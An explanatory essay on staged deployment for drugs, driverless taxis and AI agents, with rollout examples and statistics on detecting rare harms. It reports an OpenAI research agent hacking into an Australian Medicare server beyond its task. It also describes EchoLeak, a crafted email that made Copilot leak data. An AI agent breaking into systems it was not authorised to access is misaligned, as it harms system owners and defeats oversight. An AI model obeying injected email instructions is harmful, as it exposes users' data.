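# Staged geographic deployment as a safety strategy for autonomous agents

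## What staged deployment is and how cars, medicines and AI came to use it

Staged deployment means releasing a product to a small, bounded part of the world first, watching what happens there, and widening, narrowing or stopping the release based on the results. Drug companies and their regulators have worked roughly this way for decades. Driverless taxi companies do it city by city, and since 2019 some AI developers have done it with language models. AI agents, which act on computers with little supervision, are the newest candidates for the method and have the least in common with drugs and cars.

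The case for staging starts with the limits of testing before release. Developers test on a small scale and in artificial conditions, such as drug trials that screen volunteers for other illnesses, closed tracks for cars, and tasks written to test AI. These tests catch common failures but miss most rare ones. If a drug injures one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people will probably include no such injury. And if the drug is dangerous only in combination with another medicine, a trial that excludes everyone taking that medicine will miss the danger, however many people it enrolls.

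Some evidence about safety comes only from real use, so nobody can learn the true rate of a rare injury without exposing people to the risk of it. Staging limits how many people are at risk while the developer knows least, and it assigns someone to watch for harm, but it does not remove the need for that exposure.

### The basic terms

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a browser, files, code or payments. When a user asks it to rebook a flight, it searches, compares fares, fills in the forms and pays.

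A *stage* is a period of use with fixed limits on who may use the system, where, for what and how much, and it ends with a decision. A company that opens in one city and expands to five others without such a decision has grown gradually, but it has not used stages. The *unit of rollout* is whatever the company adds at each stage, such as a city, a customer group, a type of task or a permission. A system's *operating conditions* are the circumstances in which it has approval to work, which car engineers call the operational design domain.

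*Exposure* is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, counted in miles, doses, patients or agent tasks. Ten injuries in a thousand miles is a much higher rate than ten in a hundred million. The *background rate* is how often the same harm happens without the system, for example with human drivers or untreated patients.

In September 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reported that over about 270 million driverless miles its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 1,025 such crashes for human drivers over the same distance, or roughly 3.8 per million miles, and about 185 for Waymo's cars, or roughly 0.7 per million. The miles are the exposure, and 3.8 per million is the background rate. The background rate is an estimate of what human drivers would have done on those trips, and the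 82% depends on it. The analysis also covers only five metropolitan areas, all among Waymo's older markets. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, adds that the cars and their software keep changing, so the system on the road today may differ from the one that drove many of those miles.

An *adverse event* is a harm that follows use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. The definition is deliberately broad because the person who files a report usually cannot tell cause from coincidence, and counting only proven cases would exclude the harms that nobody understands yet. A *signal* is evidence of a possible new or increased harm, strong enough to investigate but short of proof. If a customer's files vanish the day after an agent tidied a folder, that is an adverse event. Forty such reports from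 customers on the same version would probably be a signal, though investigators might still trace all forty to a faulty disk driver.

### Medicines

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials in people before approval. By the US Food and Drug Administration's usual figures, phase I enrols 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. Phase II enrols up to several hundred patients with the disease to find out whether the drug seems to work and what side effects it has. Phase III enrols roughly 300 to 3,000 patients, typically over one to four years, and usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. Actual trial sizes can differ widely from these figures, with tens of thousands of people in vaccine trials and a few dozen in trials for very rare diseases.

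Many drugs fail to advance at each phase. According to the agency, about 70% of drugs move on from phase I, a third from phase II, and 25 to 30% from phase III, so six or seven in a hundred get through all three.

After approval, the drug becomes available to a much larger and more varied population, including the very old, the very ill and people on several other medicines. Surveillance then replaces trials, with doctors, patients and manufacturers reporting adverse events and regulators searching the reports for signs of safety problems. Regulators can respond with a warning, a narrower approved use or withdrawal. Staging is therefore much coarser after approval than before it. A drug that a few thousand people have taken can reach millions within a year or two without passing another checkpoint.

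### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxi companies place more of their checkpoints after the first real use. Waymo follows much the same order in every new city, according to Molla's *Waymo announces Chicago and Charlotte expansion as driverless rollout accelerates*: manual testing and mapping, then driverless operation, then a public service.

In Charlotte, the first step began in February 2026, when about a dozen cars arrived with human drivers. A Waymo employee reportedly told a resident that the cars must cover every street three times under human control before going driverless (Axios, *Waymo's driverless ride-hailing is coming to Charlotte*, 2026). Next, the software drives while a specialist sits behind the wheel. Waymo compares the software's performance with an established baseline, looks for local peculiarities and adjusts the software where needed (Waymo, *Safe, Routine, Ready*).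 It also puts the system through a formal safety review before deployment.

Waymo then removes the specialist from the car and carries its own staff as the first passengers. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that Waymo reached this stage in Denver in July 2026, about ten months after its debut there, with rides in selected neighbourhoods. Members of the public began riding on September 1. Tens of thousands of people had signed up, and the company let them in gradually, according to Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026). In the last stage, Waymo opens the service to anyone with the app.

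Waymo can still limit some access after it begins taking public riders in a city. It took its first public riders in Dallas in February 2026 and admitted nearly 150,000 people from its interest list before opening to everyone on August 4. At that date, it had not yet begun driverless testing on the city's freeways. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) calls that testing the final step before riders can use those routes. In Las Vegas, Waymo offered airport trips first to existing riders.

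Waymo now moves through its stages much faster than it did at first. In Phoenix, it began its early rider programme in 2017 and opened driverless rides to the public in 2020 (Waymo, 2022). In San Diego and Tampa in 2026, it went from announcing employee rides to opening the service to everyone in a little over three months. Waymo says it can move faster because each new city holds fewer surprises than the last. That may well be right, but the dates would look the same if the company were speeding up under commercial pressure.

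Waymo was operating in 15 US cities by mid-November 2026, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). It was giving more than half a million rides a week and had started groundwork in Toronto and Madrid.

### A proposal to regulate cars like drugs

Waymo largely chose the order of its own steps. In *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, London and Danks (2018), two philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that a public agency should run a similar process, on the model of the Food and Drug Administration. They based their argument on what a regulator can know, not on cars being especially dangerous.

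Regulators judge vehicles by performance standards, such as a requirement that the brakes stop the car within a set distance under stated conditions. Such standards require someone to be able to state the conditions. With older technology, someone always could, or a human filled the gap, as when a driver decides whether the road ahead suits cruise control. A driverless car has to make that judgement itself, by working out what kind of situation it is in and choosing behaviour that fits. Its value lies in handling situations that no one can list beforehand, so a performance standard for this ability can't be tied to a fixed set of conditions. A driving test is no substitute, because it assumes that someone who can drive a simple course can also drive on other roads, which may not be true of a driverless car.

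This puts regulators in roughly the same position as with a new drug. The product does something new in a changing environment, and nobody knows exactly when or why it works or which outside factors matter. The proposal is therefore to adopt the approach medicine uses for new drugs.

The agency would approve an "ensemble", meaning the hardware and software together with the developer's assumptions about where the vehicle will operate and what it will meet there. London and Danks imagine a delivery truck that runs between an airport and a few depots on controlled roads. If the same truck were sent to arbitrary addresses across a city, they would treat it as a different product that needs a new evaluation. They would also require a new evaluation if the truck kept its routes but its code changed.

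Testing would begin with an *early phase* of simulation and controlled physical trials, in which developers systematically vary conditions to find out where the system breaks down. *Transitional testing* would move to real roads under close monitoring, starting in ideal conditions and deliberately adding difficulty. London and Danks insist that this requires more than driving around and recording what happens. They consider a claim of two million accident-free miles relatively uninformative because it leaves out the conditions the vehicle encountered. The transitional phase would end when the developer believes the system is ready and the agency agrees. *Confirmatory testing* would then measure reliability in uncontrolled conditions over an adequate period, at first with trained engineers who supervise and log every intervention. They compare this phase to the years of monitoring that follow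 a drug's approval.

The agency would need the power to keep vehicles off the market until they met its benchmarks, to monitor them afterwards and to require changes. It could compel developers to disclose their data in confidence, and it would approve each vehicle only for the contexts in which it had met the benchmarks.

London and Danks concede that oversight would be more invasive than the car industry is used to and would probably slow development. They also expect such an agency to be hard to establish, since its benefits would be spread thinly over the public while its burdens fell on a few firms, and they grant that the industry might capture it. The most serious objection is that pedestrians, unlike patients in a clinical trial, have not given informed consent. They reply that some learning on public roads is unavoidable under any system, and that an agency with the authority to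 halt the experiment is better than none. That seems right as a comparison with existing regulation, but it is a weak answer to the objection about consent, because the power to halt the experiment protects only people it has not yet hurt.

Parts of the scheme now exist. California's Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict a company's permits until the company shows that it has fixed a fault. Britain is closer to the original idea because, before anyone may sell driverless rides in London, the Vehicle Certification Agency must list the vehicle as safe for self-driving in that city's operating conditions. This listing is one of three approvals that Popa (2026) describes in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*. No operator had obtained any of the three by mid-September 2026.

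### From GPT-2 to agents

AI developers came to staging differently, out of concern about misuse. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage with fluent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and published a version with 124 million. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The intervals between releases were for research. In one study, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of ten. The averages were 6.07 for the version released in May, 6.72 for August's and 6.91 for the full model. The full model's text was rated only slightly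 more credible than that of the August version, which was some reason to think the last release would add little danger.

OpenAI staged its release of GPT-2 in an unusual way, by model size, with no limit on who could use each version or where. Anyone could download and copy each version, so OpenAI could not narrow the release afterwards. It also did not control the pace alone, because Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, published their own full-size model in August 2019, before OpenAI released the original.

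When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model on its own servers and admitted customers from a waiting list, so it could now monitor use and cut off access. This approach grew into what the company calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of gradually stronger systems, learning from how people use and abuse each one, and giving society time to adjust before the next. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended it in the 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, arguing that a gradual transition is safer than a sudden one. The essay doesn't specify how long each step should last or what level of harm would lead the company to reverse one. By the definition above, iterative deployment is gradual, but whether it is staged depends on what the developer adds to it.

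That gap matters more for agents than it did for GPT-2. GPT-2 produced text, which a person had to act on before anyone came to harm. An agent can send a message, delete a file or make a payment itself, possibly before anyone has reviewed the action. Errors also accumulate over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices its mistakes has about a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps without one. Like a car that hits a pedestrian, an agent can harm someone who didn't choose to use it, for example by corrupting their records. The difficulty that London and Danks found with cars is also worse for agents, because a general agent's operating conditions include nearly anything a person can do with a computer.

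### Continue, widen or shrink

At the end of each stage of deploying a car, medicine or AI system, whoever runs the stage must decide whether the system is safe enough to continue as it is, safe enough to expand, or needs to be scaled back. These decisions may require different evidence. Continuing requires evidence that the harm is tolerable under present conditions. Expanding also requires reason to think that the next city or task will resemble the last. Scaling back can be justified by inconclusive evidence if the potential harm is severe enough.

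The answers can also differ between parts of a single service. On October 27, 2026, Waymo announced that it was adding nearly 250 square miles across five metropolitan areas. Two weeks later, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them had driven into a construction closure. The company then stopped freeway rides in all its markets but continued to carry passengers on city streets.

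## Dividing a rollout by place, user, task and permission

Waymo had divided its service by city, and California's freeway order divided it further by type of road. The developer of an AI agent can divide a rollout in more ways, and needs to, because location limits an agent much less than it limits a car.

### What a city boundary does for a car

A driverless taxi restricted to Phoenix can't injure anyone in Denver, because a car has to be near people to hurt them. The restriction also determines many of the operating conditions, including roads, signs, speed limits and climate, and places the service under officials who can order the cars off the road. As long as other cities have no driverless taxis, analysts can compare the city with similar ones. If injuries rise by 10% both in a city with the taxis and in similar cities without them, the taxis are probably not the cause.

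Even when a rollout is divided by city, a faulty release can cause the same error in fifteen cities on the same day if every car in the fleet runs it. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo (2025), explains how the company limits that risk. Reviewers first judge a release against twelve criteria. Waymo's safety board then decides whether to deploy it and how, using four controls.

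The board can restrict the operating conditions, for example by leaving dense fog out of the approval until it has more confidence in the cars. It can set a rollout window, during which the release reaches each city's fleet in phases, on a plan fixed beforehand. Staff watch the cars more closely during that window to see whether they perform as the review predicted. The board can also cap the whole fleet's total miles to limit exposure, and decide how to divide those miles among cities.

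A cap limits the total miles driven, but the expected number of collisions also depends on how those miles are divided between places. Suppose a release causes one minor collision per million miles in City A and, because of heavier rain, three per million in City B. With a cap of one million miles split evenly, the company should expect two collisions. If it sends 900,000 of those miles to City A, it should expect 1.2, but it will have only 100,000 miles in City B from which to learn about rain.

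Favarò and colleagues give the example of two cities that both get rain within the approved range, though one gets more of it, and less predictably. They add that Waymo does not intend its division of the miles to disfavour any city. Outsiders can't judge how tight the limits are because the paper publishes none of the company's targets, but it does report that single events have blocked a planned deployment and restricted an active one.

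### Where an agent's harm lands

An agent working for someone in Lisbon can delete a record on a server in Ohio or email a stranger in Nairobi. Knowing the user's country therefore does little to help the developer predict who might get hurt.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent instructed to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website that reports statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian body. It then got the Medicare server to run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

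OpenAI had not launched this agent in Australia or anywhere else. It was an internal system without the usual safeguards of a public model, and the company was training and evaluating its models at the time, according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Withholding OpenAI's products from every country would therefore not have prevented the breach.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff first saw it the following afternoon. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said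 its direct effects were minor.

The other advantages of a geographic boundary still partly apply. A country fixes some of an agent's operating conditions, such as language, currency, tax forms and the banking system, but not the tasks users give it. An accountant in Toronto and an accountant in Dublin may give an agent more similar tasks than an accountant and a software engineer in the same building.

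National authorities also keep some power because they can set conditions on access to their markets. Albanese said that Australia's planned standards would apply to all frontier AI companies that want to operate there, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026). A company that could lose Australian customers might then take more care with its internal agents as well. The threat of losing market access is weaker against a developer with no business in Australia, whose agents can reach Australian websites just as easily.

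Comparison between countries is weakened most. One model typically serves every market, so an update can change the agent's behaviour in all of them at once unless the developer keeps separate versions. People in a country without the agent still receive emails from it and share documents with its users, so that country is a poor control group. Countries can still be compared on harms that stay local, such as mistaken payments reported to a country's banks.

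A developer could instead limit which systems the agent may act on. For the June agent, a list of approved websites might not have been enough, because the list could well have included the Medicare site, an obvious place to look for figures on medical spending. Restricting the agent to stored copies of web pages would have stopped it, but an agent with no live access can't look up today's figures or fill in a form.

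### Agents that have opened country by country

Developers release agents by country, but often for reasons that have little to do with monitoring for harm. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser, to subscribers in the United States who paid $200 a month. The following month it added Australia, Brazil, Canada, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and many other countries, but not the European Union, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein.

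OpenAI's "dots", presented on September 29, 2026, followed a similar course. A dot is an agent that runs continuously on its own cloud computer, with its own browser and identity. It can connect to more than 4,000 applications, and El Español's *OpenAI lanza sus 'dots' en Europa* (2026) adds that it uses ChatGPT's memory of its users to anticipate what they need. At launch, OpenAI excluded Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom and gave no date for admitting them, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI lance les dots, des agents qui travaillent sans vous* (2026). On December 2 it opened dots to the whole excluded area. In the United Kingdom, subscribers to both Pro and the cheaper Plus plan gained access, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI rolls out AI assistant dots in UK* (2026).

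A company delaying a launch for safety would measure something in the markets already open, such as how often the agent pays the wrong person, and end the delay when the result was good enough. A legal delay ends when the company has satisfied its lawyers or a regulator, regardless of what has happened in the open markets. The delays in both launches look more like legal ones, because the excluded areas match the reach of European data protection law and similar laws much better than they match any difference in how people would use an agent.

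Le Recul also reports that customers on OpenAI's Business Premium plan had access everywhere from the start. If so, dots were already working in Europe while OpenAI withheld them from individual subscribers there, which would make little sense as a way to protect Europeans. OpenAI may instead have trusted companies more because they have administrators who can supervise an agent. The facts of the launch are slightly uncertain, since *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as mostly limited to selected markets outside the European Union.

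Even a delay made for legal reasons may give late markets some safety, because they receive a version that others have already tried. OpenAI made this effect harder to measure when it added countries and a cheaper plan, Plus, on the same day, December 2. If complaints in Spain then rose, analysts would have to work out whether the country or the new kind of subscriber was responsible, perhaps by comparing new Plus users in Spain with those in Brazil. Opening Europe to Pro subscribers first would have made the cause easier to identify.

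### Customers, tasks, permissions and money

Staging by customer group makes sense when the same request is harmless from one person and dangerous from another. A hospital's security team and a criminal may use identical words to ask a model to find weaknesses in the hospital's network. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

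This arrangement limits who can use the riskier version, and Anthropic can withdraw a customer's access. It is strictly a stage only if the company uses what it learns to decide whether to admit more customers. Even then, good behaviour by vetted organisations would be weak evidence of what the public would do with the same model. Anyone who steals a vetted customer's password also gets that customer's access.

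Dividing a rollout by task and permission limits what the agent can do for any user. Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers, extended its customer support agents this way. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes one that answers customers whose new card has not arrived. Its baseline version could only search a knowledge base and transfer the customer to a person. Later versions could also look up customer data and track deliveries, and eventually issue a replacement card without human help. The bank started each version on 1% of traffic and then raised the share. Other Nubank agents handle debt and credit limits, but none may make unconstrained or irrevocable decisions about either.

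Customer satisfaction with the card agent was 37 percentage points higher than with the earlier system, by the bank's own measure. This shows that the method is practical at a large scale, but not how much harm it prevented, because Gupta and colleagues report satisfaction, automation and test results but not how many cards went to the wrong address. The bank seems to have chosen which tools to add next based more on failures in testing than on a ranking of dangers.

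*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways developers can restrict an agent. These include "least-privilege" permissions, which give the agent only the access its task requires, and budgets for computing or money. A developer can stage a rollout by loosening any of these restrictions in steps. A spending limit is especially useful because it limits the worst case as well as the average. A cap of €50 a day prevents a single ruinous payment, which an agent handling only 1% of traffic could still make.

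Permissions can be less separate than they look. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since patched. An attacker could send a specially written email that made the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. An assistant that reads email takes in text from anyone who knows the address, even if the developer limits which customers can use it. Read access is therefore low-risk only if the agent has no way to send what it reads to an outsider.

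### Canary releases

Software companies often divide a release by share of traffic. In a *canary release*, a company sends the new version to a small share of computers or requests and keeps the old version for the rest. If the new version fails more often, engineers return that share to the old version. When the company chooses the share at random, the comparison is better than one between cities because, apart from the version, the two groups differ only by chance.

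In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a small configuration file, without a staged rollout, to Windows computers running its Falcon software. The file called for 21 inputs but the program supplied only 20, so the program tried to read memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, about 8.5 million computers had failed, including some at airlines, hospitals and banks. Many would not start again until someone deleted the file by hand.

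CrowdStrike staged new versions of the Falcon program itself and let customers stay a version or two behind. But it treated the configuration file as routine data and sent it to everyone after an automatic check wrongly passed it. If the company had started with one computer in a thousand, roughly 8,500 would have crashed, assuming engineers waited long enough to notice the failure before continuing. The wait would have been short because the failure was immediate and obvious. CrowdStrike later promised to send such updates to a small group first, known as a canary deployment, and to give customers more control over when they receive them.

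A developer can change an agent's behaviour by editing files that look routine, such as its instructions, its memory or the description of a tool, and some agents now make such edits themselves. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes that each such change should pass tests on fresh data and then a canary before it becomes permanent. The canary can limit the share of requests, the users or organisations exposed, the kinds of tool, the number of tool calls, the data the agent can access, its running time and its budget. Most of Waymo's controls have a counterpart among these limits. For example, limits on tool calls correspond to limits on miles, and limits on types of data correspond to limits on weather conditions.

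Lonkar thinks splitting the traffic may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises. An agent that can alter records may need *shadow mode*, in which it proposes actions on real requests but does not carry them out, or an approval mode, in which a person confirms each action. He also wants the developer to sort changes into risk tiers before testing them, so that nobody can relax the requirements after seeing a good result. Each canary needs a stated condition for stopping and a named person or body with the authority to stop it. The agent must not modify itself while the canary runs, because engineers would then be watching a different system from the one that passed the tests. Lonkar tested the statistics in a simulation but has not tried the procedure on a working agent.

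Splitting traffic by request, as websites do, works poorly for agents. An agent may work on one task for days and remember earlier ones, so each user has to stay with one version. Colleagues also share files, so if the new version damages a spreadsheet, the harm may show up among colleagues using the old version and make the difference between the groups look smaller than it is. Assigning each organisation to a single version avoids most of this, but leaves fewer and less similar groups to compare.

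### An office agent in three countries

Consider an invented company in Canada that sells an agent for small offices. The agent can read a customer's files and email, write to its documents and records, and pay its bills. The company wants to sell it in Canada, Japan and Ireland, which makes nine combinations of country and permission. It opens them in this order:

| Permission | Canada | Japan | Ireland |
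|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 2 |
| Write | Stage 2 | Stage 4 | Stage 3 |
| Pay | Stage 3 | Stage 5 | Stage 4 |

Most of the table follows from two rules. Each country gains at most one permission per stage, so if something goes wrong, the company knows which change to suspect. Outside Canada, the company opens a permission in a country only after customers there have used the permission below it and Canadian customers have used the permission itself. For example, the company allows payments in Japan only after customers have used write access in Japan and payments in Canada.

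Canada goes first because the company's engineers and support staff are there, know the local paperwork and can visit a customer. During stage 1, the agent can't send email or open outside web pages, to guard against the kind of attack that EchoLeak made possible. Japan gets read access early, although it is the least familiar market, because misreading a Japanese invoice does little damage while a person still acts on the summary. The company waits an extra stage before allowing the agent to write in Japan, so that it has time to find and correct those errors first. Ireland shares a working language with much of Canada, so the agent is allowed to write there sooner. If the company's review under European data protection law runs late, Irish customers will wait longer for read access, and the company should record the legal review as the reason so that nobody mistakes the delay for a safety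 finding.

In each country, writing begins in approval mode. When payments start, the agent may pay only Canadian suppliers that the customer has paid before, up to $1,000 a week for each customer. With 40 customers over six weeks, the agent can't misdirect more than $240,000. Restricting payments to Canadian suppliers limits where the money can go as well as who can send it, which restores some of the containment that a city boundary gives a car. Payments start separately in Ireland and Japan because each country has its own banking system, and a mistake that a Canadian bank could catch might go through in seconds elsewhere.

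The plan is slow, and it leaves little evidence for each combination. Nine combinations need nine sets of results, and a company with a few hundred customers may have only a few dozen in each. It could pool some of the results, for instance by treating read access in Canada and Ireland as one combination, if it had reason to think the agent behaves similarly in both countries.

### Fairness to the first market

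The people first exposed to an agent bear risks from which everyone later benefits. In the example, Canadian offices would lose money to errors that the company fixes before the agent reaches Japan. Customers who knew they were early and could refuse may have agreed to this, but a supplier whose records the agent corrupts has not, and Services Australia was not an early customer either. London and Danks faced the same problem with pedestrians. It is worse with agents because people outside the first market may never learn that a trial is under way.

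Compensation answers more of the objection. The first markets get the benefits early, and going first may be an advantage if a product is safer than what it replaces, as Waymo's record suggests its cars are. But the people who are injured may not be the ones who benefit. A fund that pays anyone the agent harms, without requiring them to prove fault, would also cover people who aren't party to the contract. The United States has run such a fund for vaccine injuries since the 1980s, paid for by a small tax on each dose. An agent developer could pay for a similar fund out of later sales, so that later markets, which gain from the early experience, help to pay for it.

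The choice of market matters at least as much. In 1956 researchers began the first large trial of the contraceptive pill in Puerto Rico, partly because laws on the American mainland made it hard to run there, and they did not tell many of the women they were part of an experiment. A developer that opens first wherever regulators are weakest repeats that pattern. It would do better to start where it can detect and correct harm quickly, and where the people affected can complain to an authority with power over the company. That will often be its home market. Waymo's assurance that it does not mean to disfavour any city would be more credible if the company published the criteria it uses to divide the miles.

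## How much use a stage needs before rare harms can show

The company in the office-agent example may have only a few dozen customers for each combination of country and permission. Those customers will soon encounter a fault that spoils one task in a hundred. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks will probably not appear, and the stage will then end with the same clean record as a safe agent's. The value of a clean record as evidence of safety depends mainly on how much the agent was used.

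### The chance of seeing nothing

Suppose an agent causes some harm in a fraction *p* of its tasks, and that the risk in each task is the same whatever happens in the others. Each task passes without harm with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* tasks all do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is small, this is very nearly *e*^(−*pn*), the probability of zero events under the Poisson distribution, which is the standard description of counts of rare events. The expected number of harms is *pn*, the rate times the exposure.

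If a harm occurs once in 100,000 tasks on average, a pilot of 10,000 tasks will produce 0.1 harms on average. The chance of seeing no harm is exp(−0.1), or about 90%. A developer who was reassured by a clean pilot and opened the agent to ten million tasks a month should expect about 100 harms a month.

In practice the developer doesn't know *p*, so the usual convention is to exclude any rate at which a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. Solving exp(−*pn*) = 0.05 gives *pn* = ln 20 ≈ 3.0. After *n* uses without harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*. A clean pilot of 10,000 tasks excludes only rates above 3 in 10,000, thirty times the true rate in the example. Excluding a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean tasks, or about 474,000 tasks if one harm occurs among them.

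Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or even no complications in their series of keyhole operations. They credited it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and advised using it for series of more than 30 patients.

A drug trial of 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of missing a side effect that affects one in 10,000. If no patient in the trial has the side effect, the result excludes only rates above one in 1,000, so nearly 1,000 people could still be harmed if a million later take the drug. A trial usually excludes even less, because a trial with a placebo gives the drug to only some of its patients. If half of the 3,000 receive it, the trial excludes only rates above one in 500.

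The bound is the highest rate that the evidence reasonably allows, so treating it as a best guess overstates the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the overstatement grows when people combine several such bounds. Suppose a pilot of 30,000 tasks includes no misdirected payment, no deleted file and no leaked email. The bound for each harm is 1 in 10,000, and adding the three gives 3 in 10,000. But since none of the harms occurred, the bound for a task causing any of them is also 1 in 10,000.

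The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed the harm. If customers spot only one misdirected payment in ten, 300,000 tasks without a complaint provide only about as much evidence as 30,000 tasks that were all checked and found free of misdirected payments.

### RAND's estimate for driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American policy research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Their standard was the 2013 record of American drivers: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. They used a 95% confidence level throughout.

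| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

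The top row comes from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. This demonstration requires the fewest miles, but they must all be driven without a death. The other rows require more miles because the developer has to wait for events to happen. To measure a death rate to within 20%, for example, it must observe about 96 deaths.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They called for other methods, such as simulation and pilot schemes, and for regulations designed to change as evidence came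 in. They also warned that the safety record of human drivers, the standard for comparison, changes over time. American roads had 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 and 1.09 in 2013.

The arithmetic still holds, but the assumption of a 100-car test fleet is out of date. Waymo accumulates its miles by selling rides, and by June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million without a human driver, just short of the 275 million in the first cell of the table. Even 275 million miles would settle the question of deaths only if nobody died, and Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too small for a meaningful comparison. At the 2013 human rate, the distance it has driven would produce about three deaths.

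### Waymo's record, city by city

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so comparing their rates takes fewer miles. Waymo's safety hub, a public web page of crash statistics, lists the driverless miles in each metropolitan area and the rate at which human drivers there are in crashes that seriously injure or kill someone. Multiplying the two gives the number of such crashes expected from human drivers over the same distance. The last column shows the number Waymo's cars had, inferred from the hub's rates.

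| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Human rate per million miles | Expected from humans | Chance of zero at the human rate | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.10 | 9.2 | 0.01% | 1 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.39 | 32.1 | effectively nil | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 10.1 | 0.004% | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 3.6 | 3% | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 1.9 | 15% | 0 |

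Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta all show a reduction of 100%, but the three zero counts differ greatly in strength as evidence. Cars that were only as safe as human drivers would almost never have recorded zero in Los Angeles, but would have done so about one time in seven in Atlanta. By the rule of three, the true rate in Atlanta could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, well above the human rate of 0.22.

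Austin is a borderline case. Under the rule of three, its upper bound is 0.14, just below the human rate of 0.17. Waymo's own intervals are two-sided, leaving 2.5% at each end, which raises the limit to about 3.7/*n*, or 0.175. That is just above the human rate, so by this convention Austin's record doesn't quite rule that rate out. None of this is a reason to think the service is dangerous in Atlanta or Austin, and the other cities' records make that unlikely, though how far one city's record applies to another is a separate question.

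Waymo publishes crash figures for its own cars and for the human drivers it compares them with. It takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with the federal road safety agency, and checks the serious ones against police reports. For human drivers, it uses state records of police-reported crashes and official mileage figures, limited to passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the counties where it operates. Because crowded districts have more crashes, it weights the human figures toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

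Waymo also raises the human rate for injuries of any kind to allow for unreported crashes, because the federal agency estimates that police never hear of 32% of crashes with injuries. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, an earlier study by Waymo staff (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), covered 7.1 million miles. In that study, the correction raised the human rate from 1.92 to 2.80 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 0.41, which is 85% below the human rate with the correction and 79% below it without. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, which if anything makes human drivers look slightly safer in the table than they are.

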